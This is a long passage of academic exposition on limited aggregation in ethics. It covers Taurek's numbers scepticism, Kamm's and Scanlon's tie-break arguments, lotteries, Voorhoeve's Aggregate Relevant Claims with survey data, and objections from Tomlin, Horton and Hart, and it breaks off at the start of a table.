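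Voorhoeve argues that someone who judges acts only by their outcomes could also adopt this pattern. That person would have to treat curing the billions when their claims count as a different option from curing them when their claims don't. Separating the two removes the circle. Temkin objects that we then lose the main use of transitivity, which is to let us find the best option by comparing fixed alternatives two at a time. Voorhoeve replies that transitivity matters mainly because it prevents dead ends like the trolley driver's, and that his approach still prevents them.

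This reply makes the choice between two options depend on whether a third is available. Suppose an agent is about to cure the billions rather than the 10,000 when she learns that she could save the dying person instead. According to the reply, she should now cure the 10,000. The dying person gains nothing from this, and the billions lose their cure because of an option that she doesn't take. Liao and Lim report that Tomlin and Norcross, among others, accuse limited aggregation of violating contraction consistency, which requires that an agent's choice stay the same when an option she would not have chosen is removed. Going from the last row of the table to the second violates this requirement. An agent who meets the three pairs one after another, without knowing which comes next, could also switch from the one to the 10,000, then to the billions, and then back to the one.

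I would be a stretch to call either reply cheap, but Temkin's costs more.

It leaves some agents with nothing permissible to do, and it means giving up what many people regard as part of the meaning of "better". On Kamm and Voorhoeve's view, the agent in this example always has a permissible option, although which option is permissible can depend on another that she rejects. Kamm concedes a good deal to Norcross, however, by allowing that enough headaches could be a worse outcome than a death.

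### How far the case reaches

Scanlon's case gives a good reason not to let a sum of small benefits outweigh one known person's severe suffering when everyone else stands to lose very little. This holds however large the audience is, and Norcross's chain of comparisons undermines it only if we ought always to bring about the best outcome.

The case is less helpful between those extremes. If Jones had only a mildly sprained ankle, strict pairwise comparison would still stop the broadcast, and a rule that avoids this must specify how close two harms have to be before numbers count. Van Gils thinks any such rule works only when there are no more than two groups of competing claimants. He would rather contractualists stop trying to justify Scanlon's verdict about Jones than accept that limit.

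The case also doesn't rule out adding up the grave harms prevented, since Scanlon lets an additional person break a tie between equally serious claims. And the verdict depends on the accident having already happened. Before the match, each technician faces only a tiny chance of ending up like Jones, much as each driver faces only a tiny chance of dying under Norcross's higher speed limit. A viewer who would miss the whole match might then have a stronger objection than any technician.

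## Counting equal harms without adding them together

Scanlon lets an additional person settle a choice between equally serious claims. But on his theory people can't combine their objections, so two people in danger have no stronger objection than one does. Anyone who shares his suspicion of adding up losses but still wants to save the larger group needs an argument that doesn't weigh two people's combined loss against one person's.

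### Balancing and breaking ties

The two best-known attempts rely on three cases. *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* (Doggett, 2009) sets them out with named characters. In the first, only Alan needs a life-saving medicine, and the rescuer must give it to him. In the second, Alan and Bob each need all of it, so the rescuer must save one of them but may choose either. In the third, Christine is dying too, and she and Bob need only half the medicine each, so the rescuer can save either Alan or both Bob and Christine.

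In Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, and in earlier work, Frances Kamm defends a balancing argument for saving the two:

1. Compare Alan with Bob. They have the same amount to lose, so their claims balance.
2. If they were the only people in danger, the rescuer could therefore save Bob without showing less concern for Alan.
3. Now consider Christine. Nobody is left on Alan's side to balance her claim.
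4. So the rescuer should save Christine. This also allows her to save Bob at no extra cost, and she must do so.

With larger groups, the rescuer matches people one to one until one side has no one left. In Taurek's drug case, David is matched with one of the five, and the rescuer saves the five because the other four are unmatched.

Scanlon's tie-break argument concerns principles that someone could reasonably reject. Each person's need gives the rescuer a positive reason to save that person. Bob's need changes what the rescuer may do, because without him she would have to save Alan. Scanlon argues that if a second such reason can balance the first, a third must at least be able to break the tie. Otherwise, Christine could object that her presence made no difference to the rescuer's decision. She makes this complaint only on her own behalf, so it seems to be the kind of objection that contractualism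 allows.

Doggett denies that Taurek's view ignores Christine. Her presence makes a difference because the view requires a rescuer who saves Bob to save her as well. Doggett then adds a fourth person, Diane, to Bob and Christine's side. The rule to save the larger group already favoured that side, so Diane's arrival only adds her to the people the rescuer must save. Kamm and Scanlon don't think that this treats Diane as if she didn't matter, and Taurek can defend his treatment of Christine in the same way.

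One might reply that Diane would have settled the choice if Christine had been absent. But on Taurek's view Christine has a similar backup role. If Bob had been absent, her need would have given the rescuer an alternative to saving Alan. So Christine needs a stronger complaint than that she was ignored. She has to say that her presence should have settled the choice, which Taurek disputes.

### Whether Christine's claim does the work alone

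Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, objects that the argument combines claims after all. A rescuer who considers people one at a time finds a tie between Alan and Bob and another between Alan and Christine, and neither comparison favours the larger group. Christine's claim breaks the tie only if the rescuer weighs it together with Bob's.

Henning (2023), in *Numbers without aggregation*, finds this objection convincing and notes that Kamm accepted in 2006 that her balancing argument was open to it. The objection is a serious problem for contractualists. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, admits that his formulation of the theory has serious problems, but still bases morality on individuals' reasons, which do not include a group's combined claim.

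Rahul Kumar defends the argument by holding that Alan's and Bob's claims neutralize each other. Only Christine's claim is then left to guide the rescuer, so there is nothing to add it to. Doggett finds this very odd. When only Alan and Bob are in danger, their claims can't neutralize each other completely, or the rescuer would have no reason to save anybody. So their claims must neutralize each other completely only when Christine is also in danger. But it is hard to see how the reason to save Bob could disappear because Christine needs help too and the rescuer can save her together with Bob.

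Pairing Alan with Bob is also arbitrary. If the rescuer pairs him with Christine instead, Bob becomes the tiebreaker. Either way the rescuer saves the larger group, because Alan's claim can cancel only one of the other two. A shepherd who can't count could find out which of two flocks is larger by letting the sheep out in pairs, one from each flock, until one pen was empty. He wouldn't have added anything up, but the result would still depend on the size of each flock. The balancing argument depends on numbers in the same way, so it needs some reason why a surplus of people should matter.

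Iwao Hirose tries to provide one by comparing outcomes instead of claims. His argument is a variant of another of Kamm's:

1. An outcome in which only Alan survives is exactly as good as one in which only Bob survives, because they differ only in who lives.
2. An outcome in which Bob and Christine survive is better than one in which only Bob does, because it is better for Christine and worse for nobody.
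3. So an outcome in which Bob and Christine survive is better than one in which only Alan does.

No step in Hirose's argument weighs two people against one, so he has a good answer to the charge of combining claims. But a sceptic can reject his premises. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, thinks Kamm's version ends in a stalemate. Taurek agrees that a rescuer who is going to save Bob should also save Christine if she can, but only because this is better *for Christine*. He doesn't accept that the outcome is better in itself, and the argument needs that claim before it can bring Alan into the comparison.

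The first premise is also stronger than it looks. Someone might have no preference between two careers and still have none after one of the salaries rises by ten dollars, which suggests that neither career was better but that they weren't exactly equal either. If Alan's survival and Bob's are related like this, saving both Bob and Christine might not be better than saving Alan. But an extra life is a far bigger improvement than ten dollars, so this is a fairly implausible way to resist the argument.

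In his later article on numbers scepticism, Otsuka uses a similar case to look for a contradiction in the sceptic's view. Alan, Bob and Christine are all dying, and a drug can save any one of them. The rescuer is about to save Alan when she finds a herb that makes the drug strong enough to save any two. Even a sceptic should now say that the rescuer must not save Alan alone, because she could save someone else with him. The rescuer then learns that Bob and Christine are the only pair she can save together. Usually, if we must do one of several things and all but one become impossible, we must do the one that remains. That would commit the sceptic to saving Bob and Christine rather than Alan. But Otsuka concedes that the sceptic can consistently refuse, because her reason for not saving Alan alone was that the rescuer could have saved someone with him, and this is no longer true.

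A defender of the larger group might admit that Bob's and Christine's claims combine. Doggett replies with a case in which Fred and George are both dying and the rescuer can save only one. George needs slightly less medicine than Fred, and what is left over would save Helga's finger. If claims on the same side add up, the rescuer must save George and Helga's finger. Doggett thinks the rescuer may still save Fred, and Kamm agrees, because it would be disrespectful to deny Fred a chance to live for so small a gain. Bourguignon and Mossé, in *How to Count Sore Throats*, explain similarly why curing a sore throat shouldn't break a tie between two lives. The person on the other side would lose a fair 50% chance of living, which no number of sore throats can outweigh.

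But Alan also loses a 50% chance of living when Christine breaks the tie. To distinguish the two cases, Kamm has to say that Christine's life is important enough to justify taking that chance away from Alan and that Helga's finger is not. This is plausible, but it makes her argument, like limited aggregation, depend on which claims are close enough to count. Doggett thinks nobody has given an independent account of how large a loss must be, and he sides with Taurek. Most people will find it easier to believe that a life and a finger differ in this way than that a rescuer may let two people die to save one.

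### Votes instead of sums

Henning agrees with Otsuka that people's claims to be rescued can't favour the larger group unless someone combines them. He therefore starts from a different claim, which is to have a say in the decision. A rescuer can't save everyone, but she can give everyone an equal vote. His argument runs:

1. A rescuer should respect the equal claims of the people affected to have a say.
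2. To do this, she should give each of them as much influence as impartiality permits.
3. Only majority rule gives them this much influence.
4. If they all vote for their own rescue, majority rule will select the larger group.

The third premise relies on a theorem that Kenneth May published in 1952. For a choice between two options, May proved that majority rule is the only method that meets four conditions:

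- It gives exactly one verdict for every possible set of votes, though the verdict can be a tie.
- It ignores who cast which vote.
- It treats the two options alike.
- If the result is a tie, or already favours an option, and one voter moves towards that option, then that option wins.

Suppose Alan is on one island, Bob and Christine are on another, and all three radio the captain of the only lifeboat to ask her to toss a coin. Henning thinks she should toss it, even if she believes it would be best to save the two. A surgeon likewise shouldn't operate on a patient who refuses, even when the operation would be good for him. If the captain can't contact the islanders, she should act on her best guess about how they would vote. Without other information, she can assume each of them would vote to be rescued.

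The duty to save the larger group therefore depends on what the people affected want. Henning mentions that many countries put patients who need several organs on their transplant waiting lists, although the same organs could usually save several other people. He sees nothing wrong with this if the people affected helped set the rules democratically.

Henning argues that counting votes is not a way of adding up claims, because majority rule distributes power equally. Bob and Christine have one vote each, as Alan does, and nobody gets more influence by being on the winning side. He also imagines a captain who refuses to hear the result of the vote and saves the larger group because she thinks it is right. Even if the islanders had voted for this, he says, she has violated all of their claims to a say. As far as his argument goes, her choice was no better than saving the smaller group.

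Henning avoids adding up losses, but this last consequence is hard to accept as the whole truth. If two captains ignore the vote, and one saves a million people while the other saves only one, the second has surely done something much worse. Henning allows that there may be other reasons to save more people, but his argument doesn't provide them. An equal vote is also worth little to Alan, who knows before voting that he will lose. When people vote for their own survival, majority rule gives the same result as adding up the deaths.

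### Giving the smaller group a chance

Lotteries would give Alan more than a losing vote. In Taurek's case of one against five, the main proposals compare as follows:

| Procedure | David's chance of survival | Chance for each of the five | Average number of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the larger group | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Proportional lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | About 1.7 |
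| Individualist lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | About 1.7 |

People who favour tossing a coin think that giving everyone an equal chance shows equal concern. In a proportional lottery, each person starts with an equal share of the chances, here one-sixth, and people whom the rescuer can save together pool their shares. Each person then improves the odds for their own side, but David still has some chance of being saved.

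Jens Timmermann reaches the same odds without pooling. In his individualist lottery, the rescuer spins a wheel with six equal sections, one for each person. If it stops at David, she saves him. If it stops at one of the five, she saves that person and must then save the other four, because she has enough of the drug left for them. Each of the five has a one-in-six chance of winning and a four-in-six chance of surviving because another member of the group wins. Because the wheel picks individuals rather than groups, Timmermann can say that each person counts without saying that the number of people does.

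Scanlon grants that a weighted lottery takes everyone into account, but he thinks Christine's need is a reason to save her, not merely to improve her odds. Once the rescuer has given Alan's equal need its full weight and found more reason to save the other two, Scanlon sees no reason "to reshuffle the moral deck" with a lottery. His reply depends on the tie-break argument, so it won't persuade anyone who accepts Otsuka's objection.

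Ben Saunders defends a lottery in which everyone votes and the rescuer follows one vote chosen at random. If all six people vote for themselves, this again gives David a one-in-six chance. Henning objects that if chances matter so much, people should be able to vote for chances as well as outcomes, and that one person could then manipulate the result. Suppose eight of nine voters want an option to have a 90% chance, and the ninth wants it to have 80%. If the ninth votes for 0%, the option's overall chance becomes eight-ninths of 90%, which is the 80% she wanted, even though the other eight agreed on 90%. Timmermann's wheel avoids this problem because it involves no voting.

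The average number of deaths under these lotteries depends on the sizes of the groups. If the smaller group has *n* people and the larger has *m*, saving the larger group lets *n* people die. A coin toss leads to (*n* + *m*)/2 deaths on average, and a proportional lottery to 2*nm*/(*n* + *m*), which is always less than 2*n*. With one person against a million, the proportional lottery leads to just under two deaths on average. This makes it much easier to defend than the coin toss, although there is still a tiny chance that it will save the one person and let the million die.

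Lawlor thinks that both numbers and chances matter, and that a rescuer should weigh one against the other. He suggests that a coin toss may be right between groups of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001. Compared with saving the larger group, tossing a coin saves 0.5 fewer lives on average, but it gives a million people a 50% chance of rescue that they would otherwise lack. With one person against five, it saves two fewer lives on average and gives that chance to only one person. This seems a sensible way to value fairness, but it no longer avoids comparing totals.

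### A million deaths against a billion

Limited aggregation needs none of these devices, because it openly adds up claims of similar strength. Suppose a rescuer can save either a million people or a billion others from death. All the claims are equally strong, so they are all relevant to one another. The billion have the greater total claim, so the rescuer must save them and let the million die. A utilitarian who gave every death the same weight would reach the same conclusion.

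Kamm's balancing gives this result too, since a million pairs cancel out and 999 million people remain on the larger side. So does Henning's vote, if everyone votes for their own rescue. Of the procedures in the table, only the lotteries give the million any chance of rescue, and in the proportional lottery that chance is one in 1,001.

Enough comparably serious claims can also outweigh deaths. Hart (2022), in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, thinks that a rescuer should save a hundred people from paraplegia rather than one person from death. If paralysis is close enough to death to count, and has a strength of 40 on a scale where death has 100, then 2,500,001 paralyses outweigh a million deaths. A rescuer who follows limited aggregation would then let a million people die to help people who were not in danger of dying.

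This result is hard to reach without adding claims together. *On the Moral Importance of Numbers, Relevance and the Workings of Non-Aggregative Reasoning* reports that Scanlon tentatively suggested extending his tie-break argument to such cases and that Kamm rejected the idea. A claim against paralysis doesn't balance a claim against death, so there is no tie for another person facing paralysis to break. Henning can reach the result by giving people with less at stake a smaller vote, but this requires adding the smaller votes together.

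Limited aggregation therefore still allows the grave harms an act prevents to be added up. It can justify letting a million people die if more people would otherwise have died, or if enough others would have suffered something nearly as bad. Whether it can also justify killing the million is a separate question, and Henning explicitly declines to extend his argument from rescuing people to harming them.

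## How limited aggregation decides which claims count

Under limited aggregation, enough paralyses can outweigh a death only if paralysis is close enough to death to count, so anyone who follows the view needs a test of closeness. Much of the current debate concerns Aggregate Relevant Claims (ARC), the version that Voorhoeve published in 2014.

### ARC step by step

ARC has five steps. The first three, which full aggregation shares, determine who has a claim, when claims compete and what makes a claim stronger. Under the fourth, a claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with. Under the fifth, the agent should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

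The fourth step compares claims in pairs, so the number of people on each side doesn't affect the result. A claim that fails this comparison adds nothing to the total.

To write this as a formula, let sᵢ be the strength of person i's claim, mᵢ the strength of the strongest claim that competes with it, and r a threshold between 0 and 1. The total for an option X is then

R(X) = Σ sᵢ, over every person i whom X would help and for whom sᵢ ≥ r × mᵢ,

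and the agent takes the option with the largest R. Voorhoeve asks only that a relevant claim be "sufficiently strong", so the fixed ratio is a simplification. Suppose that r is 0.1, which means that a claim counts if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim against it. On the scale where death is 100, paralysis 40 and a mild headache 0.001, ARC gives these results:

| Choice | Weaker claim divided by stronger | Does the weaker claim count? | What the agent should do |
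|---|---|---|---|
| One death or three paralyses | 0.4 | Yes | Prevent the paralyses (120 to 100) |
| One death or any number of headaches | 0.00001 | No | Prevent the death (100 to 0) |
| One paralysis or any number of headaches | 0.000025 | No | Prevent the paralysis (40 to 0) |

Headaches still count when the competing claim is less serious. If a mild ankle sprain has a strength of 0.005, a headache is a fifth as strong, and six headaches outweigh the sprain. ARC therefore avoids the absurd result that one sprain matters more than billions of headaches.

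For any r above 0, no number of claims weaker than 100 × r can outweigh a death. If r is above 0.00001 and no higher than 0.4, enough paralyses can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. If r is 0, ARC becomes full aggregation. If r is 1, it becomes the strongest-claim rule, with numbers deciding between equally strong claims.

However, the exact threshold matters a great deal for claims near it. With r at 0.1, eleven claims of strength 10 outweigh a death, but a billion claims of strength 9.9 don't. Anyone who follows ARC has to justify that result to the billion people.

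### Reasons for leaving weak claims out

Kamm's principle of irrelevant utilities excludes benefits too small to affect a choice between lives, such as a cured sore throat that would otherwise break a tie. ARC excludes them too, because a claim that weak doesn't count next to a claim to life. Kamm's appeal to respect for the person who would lose a chance to live is convincing for sore throats but less helpful for larger harms. According to Voorhoeve, Kamm thinks that in some contexts even paraplegia isn't serious enough to count against death.

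Anyone who appeals to respect for the dying person must also explain why an agent who learns that she could instead save one life must switch from curing billions of people of a slight impairment to curing 10,000 people of a considerable one. Critics find this perplexing, since the dying person dies either way.

Voorhoeve replies with an example of a kind that Kamm first analysed. A woman has a spare room and may keep it empty, because taking in an asylum seeker would go beyond her duty. Then a friend she has promised to put up asks to stay. She may not refuse him just to protect her privacy, but she may refuse him to house the asylum seeker. The promise limits her options even if she doesn't keep it, and Voorhoeve thinks a claim to life can do the same. The comparison helps, but the woman bears the burden of her changed plans herself, while in the rescue it falls on the billions who stay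 slightly impaired.

Voorhoeve's own rationale begins with the special concern each person may have for himself. Suppose P can use his resources either to save himself from paraplegia or to cure a stranger's fatal illness. Curing the stranger would be admirable, but P may put himself first. He may not put himself first if he faces only a headache. On Voorhoeve's test, a claim is relevant if its holder could permissibly put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. Taurek relied on a similar permission to argue that a bystander may save the person with less to lose, whereas Voorhoeve uses it only to decide whether to include that person's claim in the sum.

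The test gives a rescuer a reason to disregard the headaches. If she imagines herself in each person's position, with as much self-concern as morality allows, she will want the life saved every time. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, identifies this unanimity as what ultimately supports ARC. When the alternative is to prevent paraplegia, what she wants depends on whose position she imagines, so she decides by adding up the claims.

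In his later article, Voorhoeve describes the test in terms of sympathy. Following Adam Smith, he means a moralized sympathy, in which the rescuer imagines having the desires that a person in that position ought to have. This draws the line in the same place but lets him appeal to compassion as well as respect. He needs both to answer Daniel Hausman, who had discussed a 1990 recommendation by Oregon officials that Medicaid, the public health programme for poor people, give tooth capping priority over treatment for terminal appendicitis. The public was outraged. Hausman attributed the outrage to compassion and denied that it supported a rule based on respect. Voorhoeve thinks it came from both compassion and respect, and is what ARC would lead us to expect. But people could object to Oregon's ranking without believing that *no* number of capped teeth could outweigh a life.

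John Halstead objects that Voorhoeve designed the test to produce the verdicts he wanted. Voorhoeve answers that general principles and judgments about cases can support each other, and that the limits of permissible self-concern matter to morality anyway. He admits that the test assumes that comparing people one to one has some merit, and he does not try to prove this. A utilitarian who sees no merit in such comparisons therefore has no reason to accept the threshold.

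Two judgments that Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, attribute to Kamm and Victor Tadros challenge Voorhoeve's view more directly. It seems that a person may keep her own finger rather than save a stranger's life, and that no number of other people's fingers can outweigh a life. If both judgments are right, the permission is too generous to set the threshold. Voorhoeve would have to say either that we must give up a finger to save a stranger or that enough fingers outweigh a death.

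Tadros avoids this problem by treating relevance as morally basic rather than deriving it from a further principle. His view depends on a distinction between outweighing a reason and disabling it, which *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* (Mann 2022) also uses. An outweighed reason keeps its weight, so enough reasons of the same kind might still outweigh the opposing reason, whereas a disabled reason has no weight in that context. One person's headache is a good reason to hand over an aspirin, but it has no weight when doing so means letting someone else die, so even a billion headaches would add up to nothing. This explains clearly why more headaches don't help, but we still have to rely on intuition to decide which claims disable which others.

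### A gradual threshold and a constraint

Alec Walen has suggested making the cutoff less abrupt. As Mann describes the proposal, a claim gradually loses weight as the gap between it and the strongest competing claim grows, and it has no weight once the gap reaches the threshold. A headache might then count for more against the loss of a fingertip than against the loss of a whole finger.

In one simple model, the weight falls in a straight line from full weight for equal claims to none at r = 0.1. Each paralysis then keeps a third of its strength against a death, so it takes eight paralyses to outweigh the death instead of three. It takes 819 claims of strength 11, or 8,911 of strength 10.1, although ten would be enough under ARC in either case. The number required rises steeply as claims approach the threshold, rather than jumping from ten to infinity. But no number of claims at or below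 the threshold, such as those of strength 9.9, can outweigh the death.

*Aggregation with Constraints* (2020) proposes a more modest form of limited aggregation, partly to avoid the strange results ARC can give when a group's claims differ in strength. On this view, very strong individual claims sometimes make it impermissible to bring about the best outcome, an idea close to Kamm's reply to the chain of comparisons. This limits whom an agent may leave without help, so it differs from the constraint against harming.

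### What surveys have found

Supporters of all these versions rely heavily on the intuition that enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can, so it matters how many people share it. Voorhoeve reports an online survey by Rueger (2015) that asked about both comparisons. Its 532 respondents were mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a European philosophy mailing list. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) used a sample meant to represent the UK population, and Kneer and Viehoff recruited Americans online.

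| Survey | Participants analysed | Limited aggregation | Always the graver harm | Full aggregation | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rueger, reported by Voorhoeve | 532 | 63.9% | 31.2% | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Luptakova and Voorhoeve | 389 | 33% | 12% | 12% | 44% |
| Kneer and Viehoff, first experiment | 77 | 58% | 39% | 3% | 0% |

Full aggregation is unpopular in all three surveys, while support for limited aggregation varies widely. Voorhoeve warns that people interested in the topic were probably overrepresented in Rueger's sample, which makes the British figures a better guide to public opinion.

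Luptakova and Voorhoeve asked people to choose between funding a cure for a fatal autoimmune disorder and funding a cure for either paraplegia or a mildly uncomfortable nail disease. Each programme would at first cure 100 people. Participants who chose the fatal disorder then said how many people the other programme would have to cure for the two to be equally worth funding, or that no number would be enough. For the nail disease, 71% of participants said no number would be enough, compared with 13% for paraplegia.

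Most of the 44% in the last column did not put the graver condition first even when both programmes would cure 100 people. Many gave the fatal disorder and paraplegia equal priority. Some may have been refusing to make a painful choice. But Luptakova and Voorhoeve point out that a view like Taurek's could explain the answers of about 20% of participants, who saw a substantial difference between death and paraplegia and still gave them equal priority. More than half of the participants outside this 44% favoured limited aggregation.

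Kneer and Viehoff's first experiment concerned a hospital that could open only one new operating room. One option would treat ten patients with fatal appendicitis each quarter, and participants said how many patients with a lesser condition the other would have to treat to be the better choice. Ninety-four percent said no number was enough when the lesser condition was a small cyst on the hand, and 68% said the same when it was a benign brain growth causing constant and often severe headaches. The 58% in the table calls for some caution because it includes everyone who answered "no number" in some but not all of the six comparisons, which a person could do without following any consistent threshold.

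Their second experiment tested Kamm's intuition on 109 people. Sally can save only one of two women dying from snakebites, and one of the women has a husband whom Sally could also treat. When the husband had a headache that would pass in half an hour, 55% of participants wanted Sally to toss a coin. When he would otherwise get a mild headache about once a week for the rest of his life, only 22% did, and 67% wanted her to save his wife and treat him too. The first result supports Kamm. The second is a problem for ARC, because under ARC a claim strong enough to break a tie between two lives is also strong enough to be aggregated, so enough weekly headaches would outweigh a death. Probably few of the 67% would accept that, which suggests that a claim can be strong enough to break a tie between lives without being strong enough to count towards outweighing one.

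In the third experiment, 138 people first considered a hospital near a sawmill. About 66% said that no number of severed fingers could justify letting one patient die of a head injury. Everyone then chose the most serious harm they would be morally required to accept to save a stranger from a burning building. On Voorhoeve's rationale, people who think fingers are irrelevant to a life should also think they must give up a finger to save a life. About 41% of them did not think this, compared with about 60% of those who said enough fingers could outweigh the life. The difference was statistically significant and in the direction Voorhoeve's view predicts, but the overall correlation between the two sets of answers was weak and fell just short of significance. Kneer and Viehoff acknowledge that such results cannot refute Voorhoeve, because his claim is about which permissions people really have.

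### Where to draw the line

Voorhoeve's test gives little guidance without agreement on those permissions, as the answers about the burning building also show. They clustered around two very different limits on the harm we must accept to save someone's life, a bruised ankle and anything short of death. If we must accept at most a bruised ankle, a lost toe is relevant to a death and enough lost toes outweigh it, but if we must accept anything short of death, not even paralysis is relevant. Voorhoeve offers a test for where to draw the line but no number, Mann explicitly leaves the question aside, and Luptakova and Voorhoeve say their survey gives no insight into how people draw it.

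Some philosophers prefer an absolute line. They hold that any improvement for people below a certain level of well-being, however small, takes priority over any improvement for people above it, however large or widespread. The line's position doesn't depend on the competing claims, but its defenders still have to say where it is.

Dutch health officials measure the burden of an illness in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. According to Luptakova and Voorhoeve, the country's healthcare institute gives people who lose less than 0.1 QALY a year to their condition no claim on public money that could save lives. Above that threshold, the amount it considers reasonable to pay for each QALY gained rises with the burden, from €20,000 to €80,000. A mild headache that lasts a day takes away at most 1/365 of a QALY, or about 0.003, so it falls far below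 the threshold.

Hausman objects that a rule like ARC would condemn every existing public health system, because they all spend money on minor ailments. Voorhoeve replies that an untreated cold occasionally turns into a life-threatening lung infection, and in a large population this will almost certainly happen to some people. Their claims are relevant, so ARC can require a health service to treat colds if doing so prevents these infections efficiently. Taxpayers may also be willing to pay more for a system that covers common complaints, in which case treating those complaints takes nothing away from dying patients.

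## Where limited aggregation gives inconsistent verdicts

Tomlin showed that limited aggregation becomes ambiguous when a group contains claims of different strengths, and that the obvious ways of removing the ambiguity lead to verdicts that are very hard to accept. Philosophers usually test the view on simpler cases, in which everyone on the same side stands to lose the same thing. But a health service that treats colds, for example, helps a few people who might have died and many who would only have felt ill for a week.

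### Close to which claim?

Under Voorhoeve's ARC, a claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Tomlin calls the claim that sets this standard the anchor and distinguishes two readings of the rule. Under Anchor by Strength, the anchor is the strongest claim in the whole choice, even if it is on the same side as the claim being assessed. Under Anchor by Competition, the anchor is the strongest claim on the opposing side.

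The readings agree when each group is uniform. They can disagree when one group contains a dying person and someone facing a mild impairment, and the other contains people facing severe impairments. Suppose a mild impairment is close enough to a severe one to count against it, but not close enough to death. The claim to avoid the mild impairment counts under Anchor by Competition, because nobody in the other group is dying, but not under Anchor by Strength.

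Tomlin also stipulates that ten severe impairments outweigh one death and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe one. To illustrate his cases, let death have a strength of 100, severe impairment 10.1 and mild impairment 1.1, and let a claim count if it is at least a tenth as strong as its anchor.

A rescuer who follows Anchor by Competition can save either one dying person or ten people facing severe impairment. She should save the ten, whose claims total 101 against the dying person's 100. Ten people facing mild impairment then join each group. The claims of those who join the dying person count because they compete with severe impairments, but the claims of those who join the other group don't, because they compete with a death. The totals are now 111 to 101 in favour of the dying person's group, so the rescuer has to switch. One would expect the newcomers to make no difference, since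 each group gained the same number of people with the same amount to lose.

Tomlin thinks this violates what he calls Equal Consideration for Equal Claims, the principle that equally strong claims should have equal weight in the decision. In a more damaging version, one person facing mild impairment joins the dying person, and a billion people facing the same impairment join the ten. The one adds 1.1 to the dying person's side and the billion add nothing to the other, so the dying person's group wins by 101.1 to 101. Defenders of limited aggregation can't explain this by appealing to respect for the dying person, because they saw nothing disrespectful in letting that person die to save the ten before anyone else joined.

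Anchor by Strength avoids this problem by measuring every claim against the same anchor, but it has an absurd result of its own. Suppose a lifeboat crew is heading for a hundred people facing mild impairment rather than ten facing severe impairment, because the hundred's claims total 110 and the ten's total 101. The crew then learns that a dying person is with the hundred. Death is now the anchor, so the mild impairments no longer count, and the crew must turn around to save the ten because their 101 outweighs the dying person's 100. This violates what Tomlin calls the Principle of Addition, that adding a claim to a group can't make the group less worth saving when the alternative stays the same.

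One repair Tomlin considers is to count every claim of a given strength if any claim that strong, or weaker, passes the test of Anchor by Competition. Suppose a rescuer can save either a dying person or a thousand people facing mild impairment. She should save the dying person. Now suppose that saving him would also save another person from mild impairment. This extra claim counts because it competes only with claims as weak as itself, so all the other mild impairment claims count too. Adding it to the dying person's side means the rescuer should now save the thousand instead, because their claims total 1,100 against 101.1.

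Tomlin fears that no choice of anchor can satisfy both of his principles, but Anchor by Competition satisfies the Principle of Addition. Adding a person to one side may disqualify some claims on the other side, but it can't disqualify anyone else's claim on her own side, because the rule compares claims only with those on the opposing side. Satisfying this principle makes it the better of the two readings, provided that its unequal treatment of equal claims can be explained away.

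Mann (2020), in *The Relevance View*, defends this reading and maintains that the internal logic of limited aggregation is sound. One could defend it by saying that everyone's claim is put to the same test, and that two people with the same impairment get different results only because they have different competitors. That is a fair point about consistency, but it does little to answer the billion people. They weren't asking the rescuer to let someone die for their sake, since the ten severe impairments had already settled that, and they would reasonably want to know why one person with the same impairment counted for more than all of them.

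### Cancelling claims in turn

Victor Tadros suggested a different approach, in which a claim can be relevant to some of the claims it competes with and not to others. Van Gils, partly in joint work with Tomlin, turned this into a procedure called Sequential Claims-Matching:

1. Find the strongest claim, and cancel it against any equal claim on the other side.
2. If it has no equal there, look for weaker claims on the other side that are close enough to count against it.
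3. If these don't outweigh it, save the group it belongs to.
4. If they do, cancel it against just enough of them to balance it.
5. Repeat with the strongest claim that remains, until only one side has claims left.

The lifeboat now stays on course. The ten severe impairments slightly more than cancel the death, and the hundred mild impairments easily outweigh what is left. The billion people's claims also prevail, because once the death and the severe impairments cancel, they face only one person with the same impairment.

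However, claims rarely cancel exactly. Van Gils imagines one person who will lose 50 QALYs and three others who will lose 20 each. Two and a half of the weaker claims balance the stronger one, which leaves half a claim. He prefers to require that any further claim be close in strength to the remaining half, rather than to the whole claim. But he accepts that a thousandth of a very serious claim might sometimes be left over, in which case a claim as weak as a sore throat could decide the outcome.

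Limited aggregation also has trouble with exact ties. Hart compares two choices in which one person is dying on each side. In the first, someone on the second side also has a sore throat. In the other, a hundred people on that side will each lose a hand, and he assumes that no number of lost hands could outweigh a death. Hart would toss a coin in the first case but save the larger group in the second. Testing every claim against death can't give both verdicts, because it excludes the lost hands as well as the sore throat. Cancelling the two deaths against each other can't either, because even the sore throat then decides the choice when nothing remains on the other side.

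Hart proposes two thresholds, a high one for outweighing a claim and a lower one for breaking a tie. He defends this partly by arguing that a person's claim to an equal chance of being saved is weaker than her claim to be saved, so it takes less to override it. This would make sense of the survey respondents who let a husband's weekly headaches break a tie between two lives. But limited aggregation would then need a second cutoff, and its defenders have not yet agreed on where to put the first.

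### The two wards

In *Always Aggregate*, Horton (2018) extended Tomlin's argument into a dilemma that he believes no form of limited aggregation can avoid. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart (2024) sets out the dilemma with four levels of harm: death, paraplegia, the loss of a limb and the loss of a finger. Two claims at one level balance one claim at the level above. Claims can count against others up to two levels higher but no further. So four lost limbs balance a death and five outweigh it, but no number of lost fingers can balance or outweigh a death.

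A hospital director can send her resources to one of two wards. The first has a dying man in it and the second has a thousand people who will each lose a finger, so she chooses the dying man. Before she acts, a hundred people facing paraplegia arrive in his ward and five people facing the loss of a limb arrive in the other. His ward has gained more people, and they have more to lose. But what the director should do now depends on the order in which she cancels the claims:

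| | Cancel the death first | Cancel the closest claims first |
|---|---|---|
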